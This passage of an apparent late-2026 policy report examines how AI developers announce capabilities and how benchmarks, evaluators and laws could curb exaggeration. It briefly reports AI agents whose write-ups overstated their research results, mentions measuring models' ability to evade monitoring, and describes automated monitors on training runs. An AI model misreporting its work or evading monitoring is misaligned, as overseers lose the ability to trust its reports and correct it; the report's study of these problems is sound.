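| 1 August | Ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability |
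| 1 September | Astra had reached Critical |
| 3 September | The release of Astra, with its system card |

For six days, people outside OpenAI knew that Astra could solve open problems in mathematics but not that it might be able to break into well-protected systems. OpenAI does not appear to have withheld the danger for publicity, since it wrote on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. The delay was short, and the full system card followed 33 days after the mathematical results.

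The order of events may matter more for use inside the company. On 7 August OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so some of its staff had presumably been using the model with weaker protection than OpenAI by then thought necessary. It is not known whether the mathematicians were among them.

The public knew less about the newer model that produced the Navier–Stokes result. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that on 28 August it had restarted a large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It had held back such runs, meant for future versions of Astra, until new safety requirements were in place. Four days later, staff began work on the Millennium problems. The dates suggest that the restarted run produced this model, but this too is an inference, because *Path to Astra* does not connect the run to any mathematics.

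The safety documents available at the time did not measure what the new model could do. OpenAI's August post described rules for all large training runs of this kind. Automated monitors watch each run, and the system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging a problem. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff should pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is false. These rules are reassuring if staff follow them. The system card of 3 September described Astra, and a model that can solve a Millennium problem may well be better than Astra at hacking too.

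OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, but not a public report before staff use it, so the announcement did not violate the framework. Still, OpenAI seems to have found the existing practice inadequate. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any such training run continues. The company said it was still working towards complete safety cases like those used in the aviation industry.

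### The automated research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set public goals of an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

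Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. That is a fair description, but OpenAI did not write the definition after seeing the results. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the intern as a system for tasks that take a person a few days.

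OpenAI's evidence is weaker than the claim. Its best-known figure is that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human in the research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all night raises the figure by the same amount whether its experiment succeeds or fails.

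OpenAI's figures on success are more useful. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed real tasks from researchers, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are also shorter than those in the definition, which take a few days. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer figures from OpenAI. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the software that runs a finished model. These results do not contradict the announcement, since an intern may ask for help, but "intern" seems a generous name for a system with such uneven abilities.

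OpenAI's safety framework uses a different standard for the same general ability. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research, or if it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

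The intern goal concerns which tasks a system can do, while the High threshold concerns how much the system helps the whole company, so an "intern" is not necessarily further from the threshold than a "mid-career engineer." Thousands of interns working around the clock might help more than one good engineer, or they might only produce more code for people to check. The more important question for safety was how close the intern was to the self-improvement threshold, but readers could not learn this from OpenAI's September post, which mentioned the framework only in connection with cybersecurity.

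OpenAI had an interest in both announcing the intern on time and staying below a threshold that would bring new restrictions. Separate definitions of the intern and the threshold let it do both, but there is no evidence that it chose them for this reason or placed a model at the wrong level. OpenAI also drew attention to the danger. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time.

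Faster engineering does not automatically bring much faster progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and good ideas about which ones to run. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. A company could therefore have a very useful AI research intern and still be far from the Critical threshold.

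Epoch AI's test supports this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a new training technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the solution, achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain, respectively. Two newer models already knew about the technique and did better, but did not fully solve the problem.

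This early version of the test covers only one technique, so the percentages could be quite different for another problem. It also measures the creative part of research, which OpenAI's definition of an intern leaves to people. The more worrying result may be that the agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI cannot yet automate the research "but it will claim otherwise". A developer that counts successes from agents' own accounts would overestimate its progress. OpenAI partly guarded against this by counting only tasks for which its classifier could find a true outcome.

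### Declaring artificial general intelligence

For several years, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had built AGI, and at first OpenAI's own board could decide when that had happened.

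The two companies changed this in October 2025, requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies revised the agreement again, so that the payments continue until 2030 however far the technology advances.

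When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). By then the phrase was publicity rather than a contractual declaration, so it did not affect those payments. It also did not place the model at any level of the safety framework.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let outside experts check any declaration of AGI, which would have moved large sums of money between them. By contrast, a group of OpenAI's own leaders makes the formal recommendation on whether a model has reached a danger threshold. Outside organisations test some of its models, but OpenAI's framework gives none of them the final decision.

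### Choosing a measure for slowing down

In late 2026, developers began to discuss thresholds that several companies would share. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no company cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

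Loss has some attractions as a measure. Nobody wins publicity with it, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also warned that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which is where much recent progress has come from. The figures from the essay that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reprints make this clear. The right-hand column is Anthropic's capability index:

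| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the limit, while the more capable o3 would not have come close to it. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

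Kaplan's other objections are forms of Goodhart's law. A developer can change its model's loss by altering the training method or the format of the test text, without making the model safer. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to shift effort toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This is the multitask problem in reverse, since a penalty on the measured activity moves effort to the unmeasured one. Because each company calculates loss with its own code, outsiders can compare only how fast the loss curves fall, not their values.

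He proposes to combine several measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination is harder to game than one number, but a capability index has the faults of the benchmarks in it. Developers now want high scores on those benchmarks, so the main worry is exaggeration. If a high index score obliged a company to stop training, the company would gain from testing its best models with less effort, and the index could then understate capability, as danger tests can.

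The measure of research acceleration would be the most relevant to self-improvement and probably the hardest for outsiders to check. Sarma and colleagues expected companies to be reluctant to share such figures because of competition and the risk of regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic also promises in it to give outside evaluators long-term access.

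An early attempt at outside checking had mixed results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually deep access and let them publish their main conclusions freely. But it removed from the published report most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even people who had seen all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

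## Rules for testing and announcing results

Anthropic chose which parts of METR's evidence the public could read, and developers usually choose which of their own scores, failures and costs to publish. Organisers of benchmarks and contests have tried several rules that limit this choice, and mathematicians proposed more in the autumn of 2026. Few of these rules have been properly tested in AI, so some of the best evidence comes from medicine and pollution control.

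### Limits on submissions and variants

A limit on submissions reduces adaptive overfitting, in which a team uses each score to guide its next attempt. Baidu made at least 200 submissions to ImageNet when the rules would have allowed about 48. The potential for adaptive overfitting grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so keeping to the limit would have roughly halved it. A limit also reduces how much luck raises the best score, but only slightly. The best score among 200 equally good systems will exceed their true skill by about 2.75 standard deviations on average, compared with about 2.23 among 48.

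A limit on private testing has to be very low to remove most of the benefit of luck. Singh and colleagues suggested that LMArena let each developer test at most three private variants at a time. If the scores of identical variants differ by chance with a standard deviation of 11 rating points, the best of three can be expected to score about 9 points above their true rating, compared with about 22 for the best of 27. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three, so the cap would work only if LMArena also published the losing scores, as they recommended.

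Limits on submissions take organisers very little effort to impose, but honest teams get less feedback, and someone has to check for teams that use multiple accounts. The limits don't work for benchmarks whose questions and answers are public, because developers can run those privately as often as they like.

Publishing every variant's score would directly address selective reporting. Arena has declined to do it, so nobody knows how developers would respond. Some might stop testing on the site, because rivals could learn about unfinished products from the scores. A milder rule would require publishing only the number of variants. Readers could then correct for luck, as Yang and Chen did with assumed numbers, and rivals would learn very little.

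### Hidden questions and a single attempt

Hidden questions protect against contamination and tuning, but they are hard to keep hidden from the leading AI developers. Developers run their closed models on their own computers, so a tester who sends a question to such a model also sends it to the developer. The developer can promise not to keep the question, but the tester can't check whether it has kept a copy. First Proof and the Mathematical Olympiad avoid the problem by using each question only once, so somebody has to write new ones every time.

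Keeping test questions secret also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems about a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, and outsiders could not have found most of these errors because they could not see the questions.

Several test owners now run their tests themselves, often with a single attempt per problem, so developers cannot choose their best run or withhold a bad one. Epoch AI's limit of $300 per problem caps the cost of testing one model on its 68 Erdős problems at $20,400. A research organisation can afford that, but higher limits or repeated runs would quickly make testing expensive.

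A single attempt at a short test measures a model's success rate imprecisely. A model that solves seven out of ten problems could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The test owner's harness may also understate what the model can do, as the standard harness did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. And the owner needs the developer's permission to test a model that is not on sale.

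### Disclosure of funding and access

The FrontierMath affair led mathematicians and readers to ask who had paid for a benchmark and who had seen its answers. Epoch AI now publishes how many solutions OpenAI holds. With that disclosure, outsiders could compare OpenAI's scores on the problems whose solutions it holds with its scores on the problems Epoch AI had held back, and they found no clear sign of an unfair advantage.

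Disclosure takes little effort, and it would have spared Epoch AI an apology, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. If OpenAI had held every solution, readers would have known from the disclosure that the score might be inflated, but they could not have checked whether it was.

### Embargoes and official grading

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the clearest case of an organiser changing its rules after a bad experience. In 2025, companies rushed to get markers' opinions on their proofs. In 2026, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and IMO markers graded the proofs, so companies had much less reason to seek quick opinions.

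The rules deal with rushed announcements and with companies marking their own work. They take up markers' time at an event meant for students. They also apply only to companies that enter, so anyone else can run the problems once they are public and announce a score, as the coding-tool company Cline did. Even with official marking, it is unclear how much computing power or human help a company used unless the organiser supervises the whole run.

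### Problem lists registered in advance

Listing the problems before testing fixes the total against which successes are counted. Medicine has used this idea for decades, because drug trials also produce failures that nobody wants to publish. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials on heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register what they would measure, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed in those years, but less selective reporting probably explains at least part of the fall from 57% to 8%.

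The rule is harder to apply to AI. A drug trial takes years, so a company cannot easily run it secretly and register it later. But an AI model can attempt a thousand problems over a weekend, so a developer could test it privately and then register a list rich in problems the model had already solved. Registration by the developer is therefore weak protection, and somebody else should choose the problems.

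Epoch AI's lists meet that condition. When it introduced the Erdős benchmark, Epoch AI complained that nobody knew how many people had tried to solve such problems with AI, or which models and how much computing power they had used. An existing project had already translated 50 of the 68 conjectures into Lean. AI translated the other 18, and Epoch AI warned that those translations might contain errors. An error could make a problem much easier or impossible, so even a fixed list needs checking.

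For its earlier list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI had mathematicians sort problems by significance. It argued that a famous solution is an "existence proof", which shows that AI can make an important contribution but leaves many questions open. The list requires answers that a computer can check, which favours combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially good at this kind of problem. A public list of famous problems can also become a new target, because developers may work hardest on the problems it includes.

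### The advisory group's recommendations

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, which had begun training on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI wanted advice on how to release the results. It had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead and invited others to join.

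The group, AGMAI, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. They take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that the members had signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. He acknowledged that companies could ignore the group's advice, and he expected them to try to spin whatever it said for publicity. But he thought refusing to talk would give OpenAI an even easier publicity win, because it could then portray mathematicians as out of touch. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that a company with any interest in academic standards could simply have hired academics to explain them.

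AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that outside scientists cannot use. The rest of the document assumes that they will continue. The group recommended that a mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. It made a longer list of recommendations for results that nobody yet understands. OpenAI released its 722 papers a week later.

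| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |
| Search the literature for related ideas and write conventional, readable papers | Partly done; OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and was exploring alternatives |
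| For each result, give the model's name, prompts, a summary of its reasoning, time taken and estimated cost | Prompts and summaries for 10 of 372 problems; average computing for the whole release; no name for the model |
| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems posed, but little about their selection |
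| Support human understanding, with independent nonprofits distributing the money | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI did best on recommendations where the work could be automated, as with Lean proofs, or where one number was enough, and worst on the details that would let outsiders judge each result. Leech and colleagues object that even the "reasoning traces" for the ten documented problems are compressed summaries of the model's attempts. OpenAI had only a week to meet all the recommendations, though it chose the date itself.

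Some of this disclosure would take little work, since a company already has its prompts and knows roughly what it spent. It may not want to show rivals how it gets the best from a model, and they could use a list of 3,600 failures to see where the model is weak. Those are real commercial drawbacks, but they apply much less to a summary of success rates by field and difficulty.

Funding for human understanding soon followed. On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026), an established funder of science, launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. The next day, Euronews reported that OpenAI had pledged $5 million to a math foundation (*After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026). Giving money to an existing foundation fits AGMAI's advice that companies should not direct this work themselves.

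### Whether companies should stop testing open problems

OpenAI refused the request to stop, saying that testing its internal models on mathematics helps it build tools for scientists. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" and urged mathematicians to stop working with it. The association was right that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's opening request. But AGMAI had also asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible, so once OpenAI had the proofs, withholding them would have gone against another of its recommendations.

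A halt would end the race for famous problems and leave some of them for people to solve, but it would also remove a source of information. The public learned from the Navier–Stokes result that a model far stronger than anything on sale existed, weeks before they could have learned it from any safety report. Companies could get some of the same information without using up open problems by testing models on unpublished problems that a mathematician has already solved, as First Proof does. They would get less publicity, which may be why none has offered to switch.

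Mathematicians can also change what they reward. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard, recommends giving less credit for being first to prove a result, especially when AI can produce the argument with little effort, and giving more weight in hiring to clear explanations and good new questions. This resembles Holmström's advice to weaken the reward for whatever is easy to measure. Universities could protect young mathematicians this way from a race they cannot win, but they don't decide what impresses investors.

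The Harvard report also says that authors remain responsible for a paper's claims even after a computer has checked it. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says individual researchers have a similar duty to make sure their results are correct. Neither document has a means of enforcement.

### Expert checks before release

OpenAI tried another procedure when it announced three more results on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand them. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that the company had already handed the work over. The experts chose a different release strategy for each result.

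One group of shepherds received OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The group withheld the material while checking it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer had confirmed the proof was valid, but the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills. The group wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's work passed them. The group also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier research it relies on.

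The check found that the announcement did not match the theorem, a problem Lean cannot detect. It also found the missing citations that mathematicians had complained about since August. The result still held. This is only one case, but it is unusually direct evidence that a short delay can improve an announcement.

Other physicists objected to the delay because five people controlled access to an important proof. Douglas and colleagues concluded that a short, fixed hold is worthwhile, but that the group applying such a rule should not write it. On 25 November they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed, and called for a professional society to lead an open discussion. The procedure also takes a great deal of expert time, for work that OpenAI's announcement created and the experts had not asked for.

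### Protected question pools and supervised exams

Esposito and Zhang think benchmarks don't have to be either fully public or fully private. They recommend keeping the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. They also recommend publishing the procedures, such as who writes the questions, how the organisers test for contamination and when they retire a question, because this makes the benchmark harder to manipulate.

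Their model can be reduced to one line:

validity next year = (1 − loss rate) × validity this year + renewal

A benchmark's validity settles at the level where yearly losses equal yearly renewal, which is renewal divided by the loss rate. Suppose validity is the number of useful questions. A public benchmark that loses half of its useful questions each year and gains 20 settles at 40. A secret benchmark that loses a fifth and gains 20 settles at 100. If secrecy also makes the owners careless and they add only 10 useful questions a year, the secret benchmark settles at 50, only 10 more than the public one. Esposito and Zhang therefore want open procedures and independent owners as well as secrecy.

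Outsiders can correct public questions, a benefit the model leaves out. Engineers could examine SWE-bench Verified task by task because it was public. If such scrutiny raised renewal from 20 to 50 questions a year, the public benchmark would also settle at 100. Secret pools are probably still better for famous tests, where developers have the strongest reasons to tune, but the theory alone can't establish that.

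Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise called PeerBench, based on human exams such as the SAT, the American university admissions test. Every model answers secret questions in an identical, sealed computing environment that records everything. In each round, the organisers permanently retire some questions from scoring and may publish them for research. Before each test, the question writers publish a hash, a short code computed from the questions' text that changes if the text does. They later reveal a random sample of the questions so outsiders can confirm that nobody has swapped them since.

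PeerBench, proposed by Wohnig and colleagues, would make contamination, repeated attempts and selective reporting much harder. It exists only as a prototype, and it would require a steady supply of new questions, secure computers and people to run them. It relies on a network of reviewers who gain or lose reputation, but reviewers could collude, particularly if a record score is worth millions to a developer. The developer of a closed model would also have to either hand over its weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, or run the model on its own servers, which would mean the test environment was no longer sealed.

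### Evaluators who depend on the firms they test

Wohnig and colleagues hold up credit-rating agencies like Moody's as a model of credible oversight, but Moody's earns fees from the companies whose debt it rates. In 2017 it agreed to pay about $864 million to settle government claims that it had inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AI evaluators have a similar incentive to be lenient even when they take no fee, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse them access next time.

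The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories cut pollution.

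Nobody has tried the same thing with AI evaluators. Developers would pay into a common fund, and somebody else would decide who tests whom. Random assignment might be unrealistic at first, because few organisations have the skill to do the work and a developer would reasonably worry about giving strangers access to its most secret model. Central payment and random rechecks would be easier.

Developers have instead begun to let evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site. The pilot's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the pilot falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge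 to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they could catch a misleading safety claim, but their work does not include checking claims about records or solved problems.

Government institutes do not need a developer's money. Britain gave the body that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and Esposito and Zhang want more publicly funded institutes with legal protection from the companies they test. But Britain's institute has relied on voluntary access to unreleased models, and governments have their own interests. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models on 19 benchmarks and found that they trailed American models on nearly all of them. The finding may well have been accurate, but the US commerce secretary promoted it as evidence that American AI dominates.

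### What the law covers

The newest AI laws mainly concern safety, so a developer that exaggerates a mathematics score is unlikely to be penalized under them. But older laws against deceiving customers and investors also apply to claims about capability.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to official measurement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict its sale. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving it misleading information. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods and record the results for the Commission. But the Commission uses these powers to check compliance and investigate serious risks, and it has no general duty to verify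 the claims in companies' press releases.

The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the law therefore doesn't cover the testing of unreleased models. Many of the biggest mathematical results of 2026 came from such models.

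California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of risks from internal use. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by hiding its model's skill at designing biological weapons, but not by overstating the model's skill at algebra. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it might not cover a capable model if training became efficient enough.

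New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such requirement in any American state. Audits could expose a danger test that a company ran half-heartedly, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that how much they expose will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

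American consumer law covers claims about AI capability. Companies must not mislead consumers about anything that would affect their decisions, and they need a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, and the FTC noted that the underlying model had been built for academic writing. The case was about overfitting, though in a product far less famous than ChatGPT. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but it reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

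Among the benchmark records, Llama 4 Maverick's is probably the closest to a consumer protection case, because Meta used one model's rating to promote another, though Meta's note on the chart would be a strong defence. A phrase like "Welcome to the AGI era" is probably too vague for a court to call false. Competitors can also sue over false advertising, and they have the motive and skill to rerun a benchmark.

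Securities law forbids materially false statements to investors, including investors in private companies. In 2025 federal authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed its purchases. They alleged that people did nearly all the work. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission unless it makes a statement misleading. A company that announces ten solved problems without mentioning 490 failures could argue that it never suggested a success rate. Investors would answer that the omission made the announcement misleading, and it is uncertain who would win.

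| Law | Status in December 2026 | Safety reports | Claims about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Indirectly, through official evaluations and records |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | Only if they concern catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes | Not in general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Yes | Not in general |
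| US consumer protection | In force | If they mislead consumers | Yes, if they mislead consumers |
| US securities law | In force | If they mislead investors | Yes, if they mislead investors |

Legal action is also slow and expensive. A frontier model can lose half of its revenue share within twelve weeks, so by the time a court judged an announcement, few people would usually still be using the product. Even so, the threat of a penalty may make companies more careful with footnotes.

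### How well each measure is supported

| Measure | Distortion it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on submissions | Adaptive overfitting and, to a lesser extent, luck | Moderate: clear theory, but Baidu evaded the best-known limit |
| Hidden questions | Contamination and tuning | Moderate to strong: re-tests found inflated scores in some models, but hidden sets can contain errors |
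| One attempt, run by the test's owner | Selective reporting and unequal elicitation | Moderate: it works in practice, but samples are small |
| Publication of every variant | Selective reporting | Weak: sound theory, but Arena has declined to try it |
| Disclosure of funding and data access | Hidden conflicts of interest | Moderate: it made a useful check of FrontierMath possible |
| Embargoes and official grading | Haste and self-marking | Moderate: one contest, with a clearer procedure after the change |
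| Problem lists chosen by outsiders | Missing denominators | Strong in medicine, early in AI |
| Reporting of attempts, cost and human help | Missing denominators, hidden costs and overstated autonomy | Moderate: partial disclosure in October 2026 already made a rough success rate possible |
| Expert checks before release | Results that do not match the announcement, and missing credit | Promising: one case, which found both faults |
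| Secret questions with open procedures | Contamination and developers' influence over a benchmark | Weak: mainly theory and a prototype |
| Independent selection and payment of evaluators | Evaluators who favour the firms they test | Strong for factory audits, untested in AI |
| Penalties for misleading claims | Exaggeration to customers and investors | Weak for benchmark records: the cases cited above concern simpler products |
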